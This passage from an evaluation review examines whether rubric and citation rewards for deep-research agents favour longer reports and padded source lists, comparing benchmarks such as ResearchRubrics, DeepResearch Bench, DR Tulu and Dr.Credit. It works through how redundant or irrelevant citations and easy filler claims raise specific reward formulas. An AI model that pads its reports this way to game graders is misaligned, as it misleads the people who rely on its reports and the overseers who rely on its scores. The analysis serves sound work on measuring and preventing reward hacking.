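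Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations don't establish that the rubric's balance caused the longer answers. They never trained a model on a more balanced rubric, and they ran each set-up only once. Something else in the training could have contributed. Researchers at Salesforce, for example, attributed the growth in tool calls to how the update treated long attempts.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the model on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria and omission criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the original's, and their overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. The researchers consider these smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria. But the model hadn't trained on HealthBench, so that balance can't have affected how it wrote. Differences between the questions are a more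 likely explanation.

The panel rated the longer answers worse overall, but their score on the doctors' criteria rose from 0.21 to 0.31. At least some of the added text was therefore what doctors thought an answer should contain.

### Longer research reports and their scores

The medical answers were short, and a research report has more reason to be long. Several groups have measured whether judge models give longer reports higher scores, with mixed results.

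In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial research agents on 101 questions and graded their reports against 2,593 criteria written by people. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and the weights are negative for faults such as errors, tangents and wordiness. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and met 67.7% of the weighted criteria, while ChatGPT's averaged 6,300 words and met 66.4%. Perplexity's averaged 1,800 words and met 56.6%.

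Length correlated with score at roughly 0.24 to 0.28 among the reports from Gemini and from ChatGPT, so differences in length account for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Each agent wrote only one report per question, so the correlation mixes the effect of length with differences between questions.

*RubricAtlas* (2026) found a clearer relationship between report length and score among ten agents. Scores rose by 9.2 points for each unit of log length under one judge model and by 5.7 under another. If these are natural logarithms, a report twice as long scored about 6.4 points higher under the first judge and 4.0 under the second. The paper doesn't claim that length caused the difference.

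It also reports that agents that opened more pages for a question tended to write longer reports on it, with a correlation of 0.44. In an analysis that included both, length was strongly associated with the score, but page reads had only a weak and uncertain association. Much of the association between reading and scores ran through the length of the report, so it doesn't by itself show that the judges were rewarding thorough research.

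Other measurements found little or no preference for length. Across the 800 reports that Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected for *DEER*, 16 on each of 50 questions, the correlation between length and average quality score was −0.02. For 36 of the questions, it was between −0.2 and 0.2. *Caesar* (2026), which tests agents on creative questions, found a correlation of 0.47 across all the agents but −0.13 among research agents alone. The research agents wrote longer and better answers than the simpler ones, so combining the two groups made length look more valuable than it was.

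The type of criterion may explain part of the disagreement. ResearchRubrics mostly checks whether a report contains particular things, so a longer report has more chances to succeed. Han and colleagues use the same 101 items for every report, and many of them grade how well the report does what it attempts. Added text creates more chances to fail on those items. If this explanation is right, a trainer could weaken the incentive to write more by grading a passage's quality as well as its presence.

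### Padding or wanted content

Longer reports can score higher without being padded. Sharma and colleagues think they score better mainly because they cover more of the criteria. They acknowledge that judges might still favour length when marking single criteria, and say that testing this would require varying a report's length while keeping its information constant.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on answers shorter than research reports. Given an answer and a version expanded with filler, three of the judges clearly preferred the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. The judges could also recognise a complete answer when it was shown beside a shortened one, so a model can prefer padding even if it can tell when content is missing.

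*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports evidence that length alone doesn't raise scores. Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But answers from one family of models averaged about 230 characters and those from another about 520, and their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868. Judges following a rubric apparently gave credit for the points an answer covered, regardless of its length. These answers were only a few sentences long, though, so they contained little filler for judges to overlook.

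For reports, the most direct evidence comes from *DRBench Pro* (2026), which measures how much expert knowledge a report contains. The researchers reran agents on 24 questions with a 1,200-word target, leaving the agents' research settings unchanged. With Qwen3.8 Max as the underlying model, the average report shrank from 2,252 words to 1,198, and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%.

The text missing from the short reports evidently contained some wanted knowledge, but much less per word. The short reports earned about 3.6 percentage points per 100 words, while the additional thousand words in the long ones earned about 0.55 per 100. (This assumes that the long reports contained everything in the short ones, which may not be true, since the agent wrote them separately.) A coverage score rewards the agent for writing those extra words, even though a busy reader could reasonably decide not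 to read them.

*MMReview* (2025) found that language models gave longer scientific papers higher scores, a pattern that didn't match human reviewers' judgements. Peer review differs from marking a research report, but both involve assessing a long technical document.

### Judging reports of equal length

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tried to control for length. They built 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question, took the correct ranking from existing rubrics, and checked it with human annotators. Reports in a set were supposed to differ in length by no more than 10%, excluding URLs. Nineteen models then had to pick the best report without seeing the rubric.

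Seven large general models chose correctly in 75% to 92% of the pairs. Since the reports were about equally long, the models can't usually have chosen correctly by picking the longer one. Removing the web addresses hardly changed their accuracy, so long strings of links don't seem to have affected their choices either.

Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong choices by hand and attributed only four (7.7%) to a preference for length or elaborate structure. That figure probably understates how often the mistake would occur among ordinary reports, because matching the reports removed most opportunities for it.

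In one example, two reports answered a question about a method of connecting software to AI models. The better report was short and cited the official specification. The other was four times as long, and its only performance figures came from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the longer one for its diagrams, code, headings and figures. It is hard to see how this pair passed the length filter, unless links made up much of the longer file.

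In 63.5% of the wrong choices, the judge used standards that weren't in the rubric, such as how recent the sources were. Liu and colleagues treat this as the judge's error because their correct rankings come from rubrics. When judges with and without a rubric disagree, Mahmoud and colleagues instead take the judgement without the rubric as the better guide to overall quality. Both can be right about their own data, since the rubrics differ, but the conclusion that longer answers are worse depends on whether we trust the judgement made with the rubric or the one made without it.

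Dropping rubrics from training wouldn't be an easy solution. When the judges in *DeepResearch RewardBench* scored each report separately without a rubric, they mostly gave 80 or 85, and their accuracy on pairs was about 25 points lower than when they compared the reports directly. If those scores were used as rewards, GRPO would magnify the small differences between them.

Human checks don't show which standard is better. The annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* used the rubrics in their comparisons, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts only on individual criteria. Neither team asked people who needed an answer whether they would have preferred the longer one.

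## Counting citations: DeepResearch Bench, user votes and source audits

An agent can add sources to a report without adding evidence, just as it can add text without adding content. Whether it gains by doing so depends on who counts the citations and how. DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks used to test both DR Tulu and Dr.Credit, gives reports separate scores for quality and citations, and sources count very differently toward each.

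### A quality score that leaves out the citations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 tasks from experienced specialists in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. The mix of subjects follows that of about 44,000 research requests people had sent to a chatbot.

Their quality score is called RACE. For each task, a judge model writes criteria under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It also decides how much weight each heading deserves. It then marks the agent's report and a reference report from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and the software compares their weighted marks:

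RACE score = report's mark ÷ (report's mark + reference's mark)

A report as good as the reference scores 50%. If a report is marked 6 and the reference 8, the report scores 6 ÷ (6 + 8), or 43%. Gemini's research agent wrote the reference reports by the end of April 2025.

Before the judge reads a report, another step removes its citations and reference list, because long or complicated citations can distort the scores. Padding the list therefore can't raise a RACE score directly, but a report with no sources could score as well as a carefully sourced one.

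Extra text can still raise the score, even when it makes the report less readable. One example in the judge's instructions gives comprehensiveness a weight of 0.30 and readability 0.15. With these weights, if a report gets 7 on every dimension and the reference report gets 8, the report scores 7 ÷ (7 + 8), or 46.7%. If the agent then adds material that raises comprehensiveness to 8 and lowers readability to 6, the report's weighted mark rises to 7.15 and its score to 47.2%.

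That tradeoff may suit some readers. On the 50 Chinese tasks, RACE's scores matched human experts' preferences in 71% of report pairs, while the experts agreed with one another in 68%. But the experts rated reports under the same four headings as RACE, so this agreement doesn't show that the headings cover everything a reader needs.

### A count of supported citations

The citation score, FACT, works in three steps:

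1. A judge model extracts the report's statements and pairs each one with the web address it cites.
2. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the judge keeps only one of those pairs.
3. The software fetches each page, and the judge decides whether its text supports the statement.

FACT then reports two figures:

citation accuracy = supported pairs ÷ all pairs, averaged over the tasks

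effective citations = supported pairs in all reports ÷ number of tasks

On 100 sampled pairs, the judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of the pairs they marked as supported and 92% of those they marked as unsupported, so judge errors are unlikely to explain large differences between agents.

Du and colleagues collected reports from four commercial research agents in April and early May 2025. All four products have changed since then, so the results describe only the earlier versions.

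| Agent | RACE score | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |

Gemini's agent had by far the most effective citations, but its reports also contained the most unsupported ones. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives a rough total for each agent. By that estimate, a Gemini report contained about 25 unsupported pairs, an OpenAI report about 12 and a Perplexity report three or four. (The estimate is rough because accuracy is an average over tasks.)

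Du and colleagues point out that Gemini's agent also had the highest score for comprehensiveness. Among general models with a search tool, however, reports with more citations weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 32.9 effective citations per report and a RACE score of 35.1, while Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had 8.4 and scored 40.2.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran more recent models on the RACE part of the test, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge. GPT-5.6-luna scored 48.8, Kimi K3 48.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 45.5. These scores are similar to the 2025 ones, but that isn't evidence that research agents haven't improved, because the newer models used Dr.Credit's simple search tools and a small context, and a different judge marked their reports. The comparison includes no FACT scores, so it can't show whether citation counts have risen since 2025.

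*DRBench Pro*, another recent benchmark, focuses on coverage. It checks reports against an average of about 306 criteria per question, each based on a link between two Wikipedia articles. Claude Opus 5 leads with 57.0% overall coverage, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0% and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research with 49.5%. A claim can earn coverage credit regardless of how many sources the agent cites for it, even if it cites none.

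### One report under three scoring rules

FACT measures finished reports, while DR Tulu and Dr.Credit used citation rewards in training. A single example shows how differently they treat padding.

Suppose a report on street lamps makes ten claims, each with one source that fully supports it. The claim about energy savings cites a neighbouring town's audit. A padded version adds a second source to each claim that only repeats the first, such as a newspaper article that gives the audit's figure. Another version instead adds an irrelevant page to each claim, such as one about solar panels.

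FACT gives the original report 100% accuracy and ten effective citations. With the newspaper articles added, it counts 20 pairs of claim and web address, all supported, so effective citations double and accuracy stays at 100%. The step that removes duplicates doesn't prevent this, because it merges pairs only when they cite the same page. Du and colleagues write that it leaves each unique claim represented only once, but under their definition, a claim with two web addresses makes two pairs. With the irrelevant pages added instead, FACT also counts 20 pairs, but only ten are supported, so accuracy halves and effective citations stay at ten.

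DR Tulu's reward scores each claim separately. Shao and colleagues join all the sources cited for a claim into one text. The judge rates how well the text supports the claim (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether it is relevant (1 or 0). Then

claim score = 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of valid sources

A source is valid if it is among the results the agent retrieved. The original report and the version with redundant articles both earn the full reward of 1. The version with irrelevant pages probably does too, because the joined text still contains the audit and fully supports the claim. The claim would score zero if a strict judge called the joined text irrelevant because of the solar panels, but the rule doesn't require the judge to check each source separately. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, who built the DeepRubric dataset, adapted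 this reward for their own agent and also join the sources.

Dr.Credit's reward uses the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but it replaces relevance with the share of sources that support the claim individually:

claim score = 2 × joint support × supporting share ÷ (joint support + supporting share)

The redundant articles each support their claims, so the claim score stays at 1. If an irrelevant page is cited beside every good source, the share of sources that support their claims falls to 0.5 and the claim score falls to 0.67 (2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5). The overall citation reward falls only to 0.80, because the irrelevant pages are still valid sources.

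| Version of the report | FACT accuracy | FACT effective citations | DR Tulu's citation reward | Dr.Credit's citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good source per claim | 100% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant source added | 100% | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant source added | 50% | 10 | probably 1 | 0.80 |

Citations make up 15% of Dr.Credit's outcome reward, so the irrelevant pages lower that reward by 0.03. This is small compared with the rubric's 70% share, but GRPO can magnify the difference when a group's reports are otherwise alike. With three irrelevant pages beside each good source, the claim score falls further, to 0.40, and the citation reward falls to 0.64.

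None of the three rules gives an agent a reason to leave out the newspaper articles. Including them raises FACT's count and doesn't change the two training rewards. Dr.Credit discourages the repetition earlier, by giving no process credit for opening a page that only repeats known evidence.

An older training reward had the same problem. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) gives each citation its own positive or negative reward. The reward is positive if all the cited sources together support the sentence and either this source supports it alone or the others fail to support it without this one. The solar-panel page fails this test, but the newspaper article passes because it supports the sentence alone. If the trainer adds up the rewards for each citation, the redundant article increases the total.

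That rule does handle one case well. Suppose an agent writes that the lamps halved energy use and cost £200 each, and cites one page for each fact. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but removing either leaves it unsupported, so both citations count as useful. Under Dr.Credit's rule, the result depends on whether a page that supports half a claim counts towards the supporting share, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues don't specify. If it doesn't, the share is zero and the agent earns nothing for support, even though it cited both facts accurately.

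Banning every redundant source wouldn't be a good solution either. If a second town measured its own energy saving and got the same result, citing both audits would give the councillor better evidence, while citing a newspaper that repeats the first audit would add none. A judge that only checks whether a page supports a claim would score both the same, because telling them apart requires knowing where each page got its figure.

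### Padding with sentences

DR Tulu's citation reward averages over claims, so an agent can also raise it by adding claims that are easy to support. Suppose a report has five well-supported claims and five unsupported ones, all with valid citations. The average claim score is 0.5, and the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.70. If the agent adds ten well-sourced but irrelevant statements, the average rises to 0.75 and the reward to 0.85, even though the five unsupported claims are unchanged.

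Shao and colleagues foresaw this strategy and used negative rubric criteria to discourage it. They also report that during reinforcement learning, their agent's citation precision rose by 25.2 points and its citation recall by 20.0 on their benchmark of scientific literature questions. The agent evidently became better at matching sources to claims, but these scores don't measure how many claims or citations a reader didn't need.

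One of the paper's published reports does repeat itself a good deal. The report addresses the question of how a particular gene variant, linked to a rare form of migraine, causes disease. Its first 29 citations point to only 14 retrieved passages, which seem from their labels to have come from three tool calls. The agent cites one passage four times for nearly the same point, that only certain mutations in the gene cause a loss of coordination alongside the migraine. It even adds citations to a list of laboratory experiments that might settle the question, including one for what the gene encodes.

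These repeats fit the definition of source padding, because citations after the first give the reader no new support. The agent needed no additional searches to produce them. FACT would merge the repeated statements into one pair if they linked to the same page, whereas DR Tulu's reward includes every repeat in the average. This example shows that an agent can cite heavily after very little searching, but a single example can't show how common this is or whether the reward caused it.

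### What users vote for

Developers may also use human preferences to choose between models. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what people prefer in answers that draw on web searches. On their website, a user asked a question, received answers from two anonymous models and could vote for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the researchers gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes on 13 models, from users in 136 countries.

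They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from the results of paired contests. In its basic form,

chance that answer A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A))

The researchers estimated how much each feature of an answer, such as its number of citations, contributed to the answer's strength. The last column below converts each estimate into the chance that an answer one unit ahead on that feature wins an otherwise even contest. The units are normalised differences, so one unit isn't one citation or one word.

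| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

The last two rows come from a smaller analysis of roughly 800 conversations, in which a language model compared each claim with the page it cited. Users favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with more supporting ones. They may not have opened the links. If so, the street-lamp report would have pleased them about as much with the solar-panel pages as with the newspaper articles, although the solar-panel pages would have halved its accuracy score under FACT.

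Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Longer answers have room for more citations and won more often, so some of the apparent preference for citations may be a preference for length. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have had other qualities that users liked. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same answer with and without the extra citations, and then with irrelevant links in place of good ones.

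The models with the most citations did not always win. Models that reason before answering generally did better, yet they cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. Miroyan and colleagues saw in the models' working notes that they discarded irrelevant pages. However, one Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests with a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. Models with more material also tended to cite more, so the extra citations may have accompanied better answers.

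The answers were also much shorter than research reports. Replies to requests for a single fact averaged 168 words and 5.7 citations, and replies to requests for recommendations averaged 6.9 citations. Users might judge a report with a hundred citations differently, though they seem unlikely to check more of them.

Using such votes as a reward would probably teach a model to cite more, whether or not the citations helped. The model could satisfy those users without opening another page, so an increase in citations would reflect what the voters liked and provide hardly any evidence of what the model wanted to know.

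### Auditing the sources that products list

A citation count can't show whether a report needed every source on its list. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) audited deployed search engines and research agents with eight measures of their text, sources and citations. They split each answer into statements, then built one table of the sources each statement cites and another of the sources that support it.

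Together, such tables can reveal several kinds of padding. Suppose a short report on street lamps lists four sources for its figures on energy saving and price:

| Source listed | The report cites it for | It supports |
|---|---|---|
| Town audit | Energy saving and price | Energy saving and price |
| Newspaper article | Energy saving | Energy saving |
| Solar-panel page | Price | Neither |
| Lamp maker's brochure | Neither | Neither |

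The brochure is in the list, but no statement cites it. The solar-panel page is cited, but it doesn't support the statement that cites it. The newspaper article is accurate but unnecessary, because the audit already supports the same figure. FACT would penalise only the solar-panel page. It would leave out the brochure, which belongs to no pair, and count the newspaper article as an effective citation.

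Venkit and colleagues found citation accuracy of between 40% and 80%, depending on the system. Many statements had no support in any of the sources the system listed. Research modes made answers less overconfident and could cite thoroughly, but a large share of their statements still lacked support. Their answers to debatable questions were also very one-sided, despite the more thorough citation.

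These 2025 figures aren't directly comparable with the FACT accuracies of 78% to 90% that Du and colleagues measured for their four research agents, because the questions and methods were different. Both teams found that many citations in products people were using didn't support the claims they were attached to. Such mistakes could come from an agent that gathered sources to understand a subject, or from one that attached links to sentences it had already decided to write.

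### Pages read and pages cited

To learn whether an agent gathered too much, one has to compare the pages it opened with the pages it cited.

| | The report cites the page | The report doesn't cite the page |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent opened the page** | Ordinary use, or padding if the page adds nothing | A dead end, a useful check or extra gathering |
| **The agent didn't open the page** | Reliance on the extract in a search result, or padding | An ordinary unused search result |

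Suppose one agent researching the street lamps opens 8 pages and cites 25, while another opens 25 and cites 8. The first cites at least 17 pages it never opened, and the second opened at least 17 that it doesn't cite. A reader who sees only the source lists would think the first agent had done more research, although it opened less than a third as many pages.

The first agent may not have invented anything. A search returns several results, each with a short extract, and an agent can cite those extracts without opening the pages. Under DR Tulu's instructions, these extracts count as valid evidence. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists reliance on extracts as a distinct error, called surface-level skimming. This can happen even when an agent searches a lot. In the budget experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, for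 example, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched many times per question but opened hardly any pages.

Some judges are lenient about such sources. When only a source's title is available, one judge prompt in the paper by Shao and colleagues tells the judge to accept the source as supporting if the title suggests that the paper is likely relevant. FACT checks the page's text, but it fetches the page separately, so an agent can earn an effective citation for a page the agent never read.

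Dr.Credit's instructions are stricter. The agent may cite only pages it has successfully opened, and search extracts don't count. Judging by their visit counts, with at most two pages per visit, Dr.Credit could cite no more than about six different pages per report on average, and the baseline no more than about ten. Under this rule, a longer source list is evidence that the agent read more, but not that it wanted more information, because it may have opened the pages in order to cite them.

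When an agent lists a source it neither read nor used, the simplest explanation is that it is padding its report. The citation makes the report look better researched but gives the agent no information. An agent that wanted information would have more reason to open the page than to list it.

Pages that an agent reads but doesn't cite are a better sign of extra gathering, because they add nothing to the visible list. They get no credit under FACT or either training reward for citations, although they might under a reward that counts calls. But careful researchers also read more than they cite, so uncited pages suggest extra gathering mainly when the agent opened them after it had support for every claim. An agent may also gather the right amount but write a poor report because it fails to use relevant evidence it retrieved, which Yu and colleagues call observation neglect.

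Researchers could use existing data to start measuring how much of what agents find goes uncited. Miroyan and colleagues published the web addresses that each system retrieved along with its answers, so anyone can compare what the systems found with what they cited. OpenAI's records of its research agent's runs also list the pages the agent opened.
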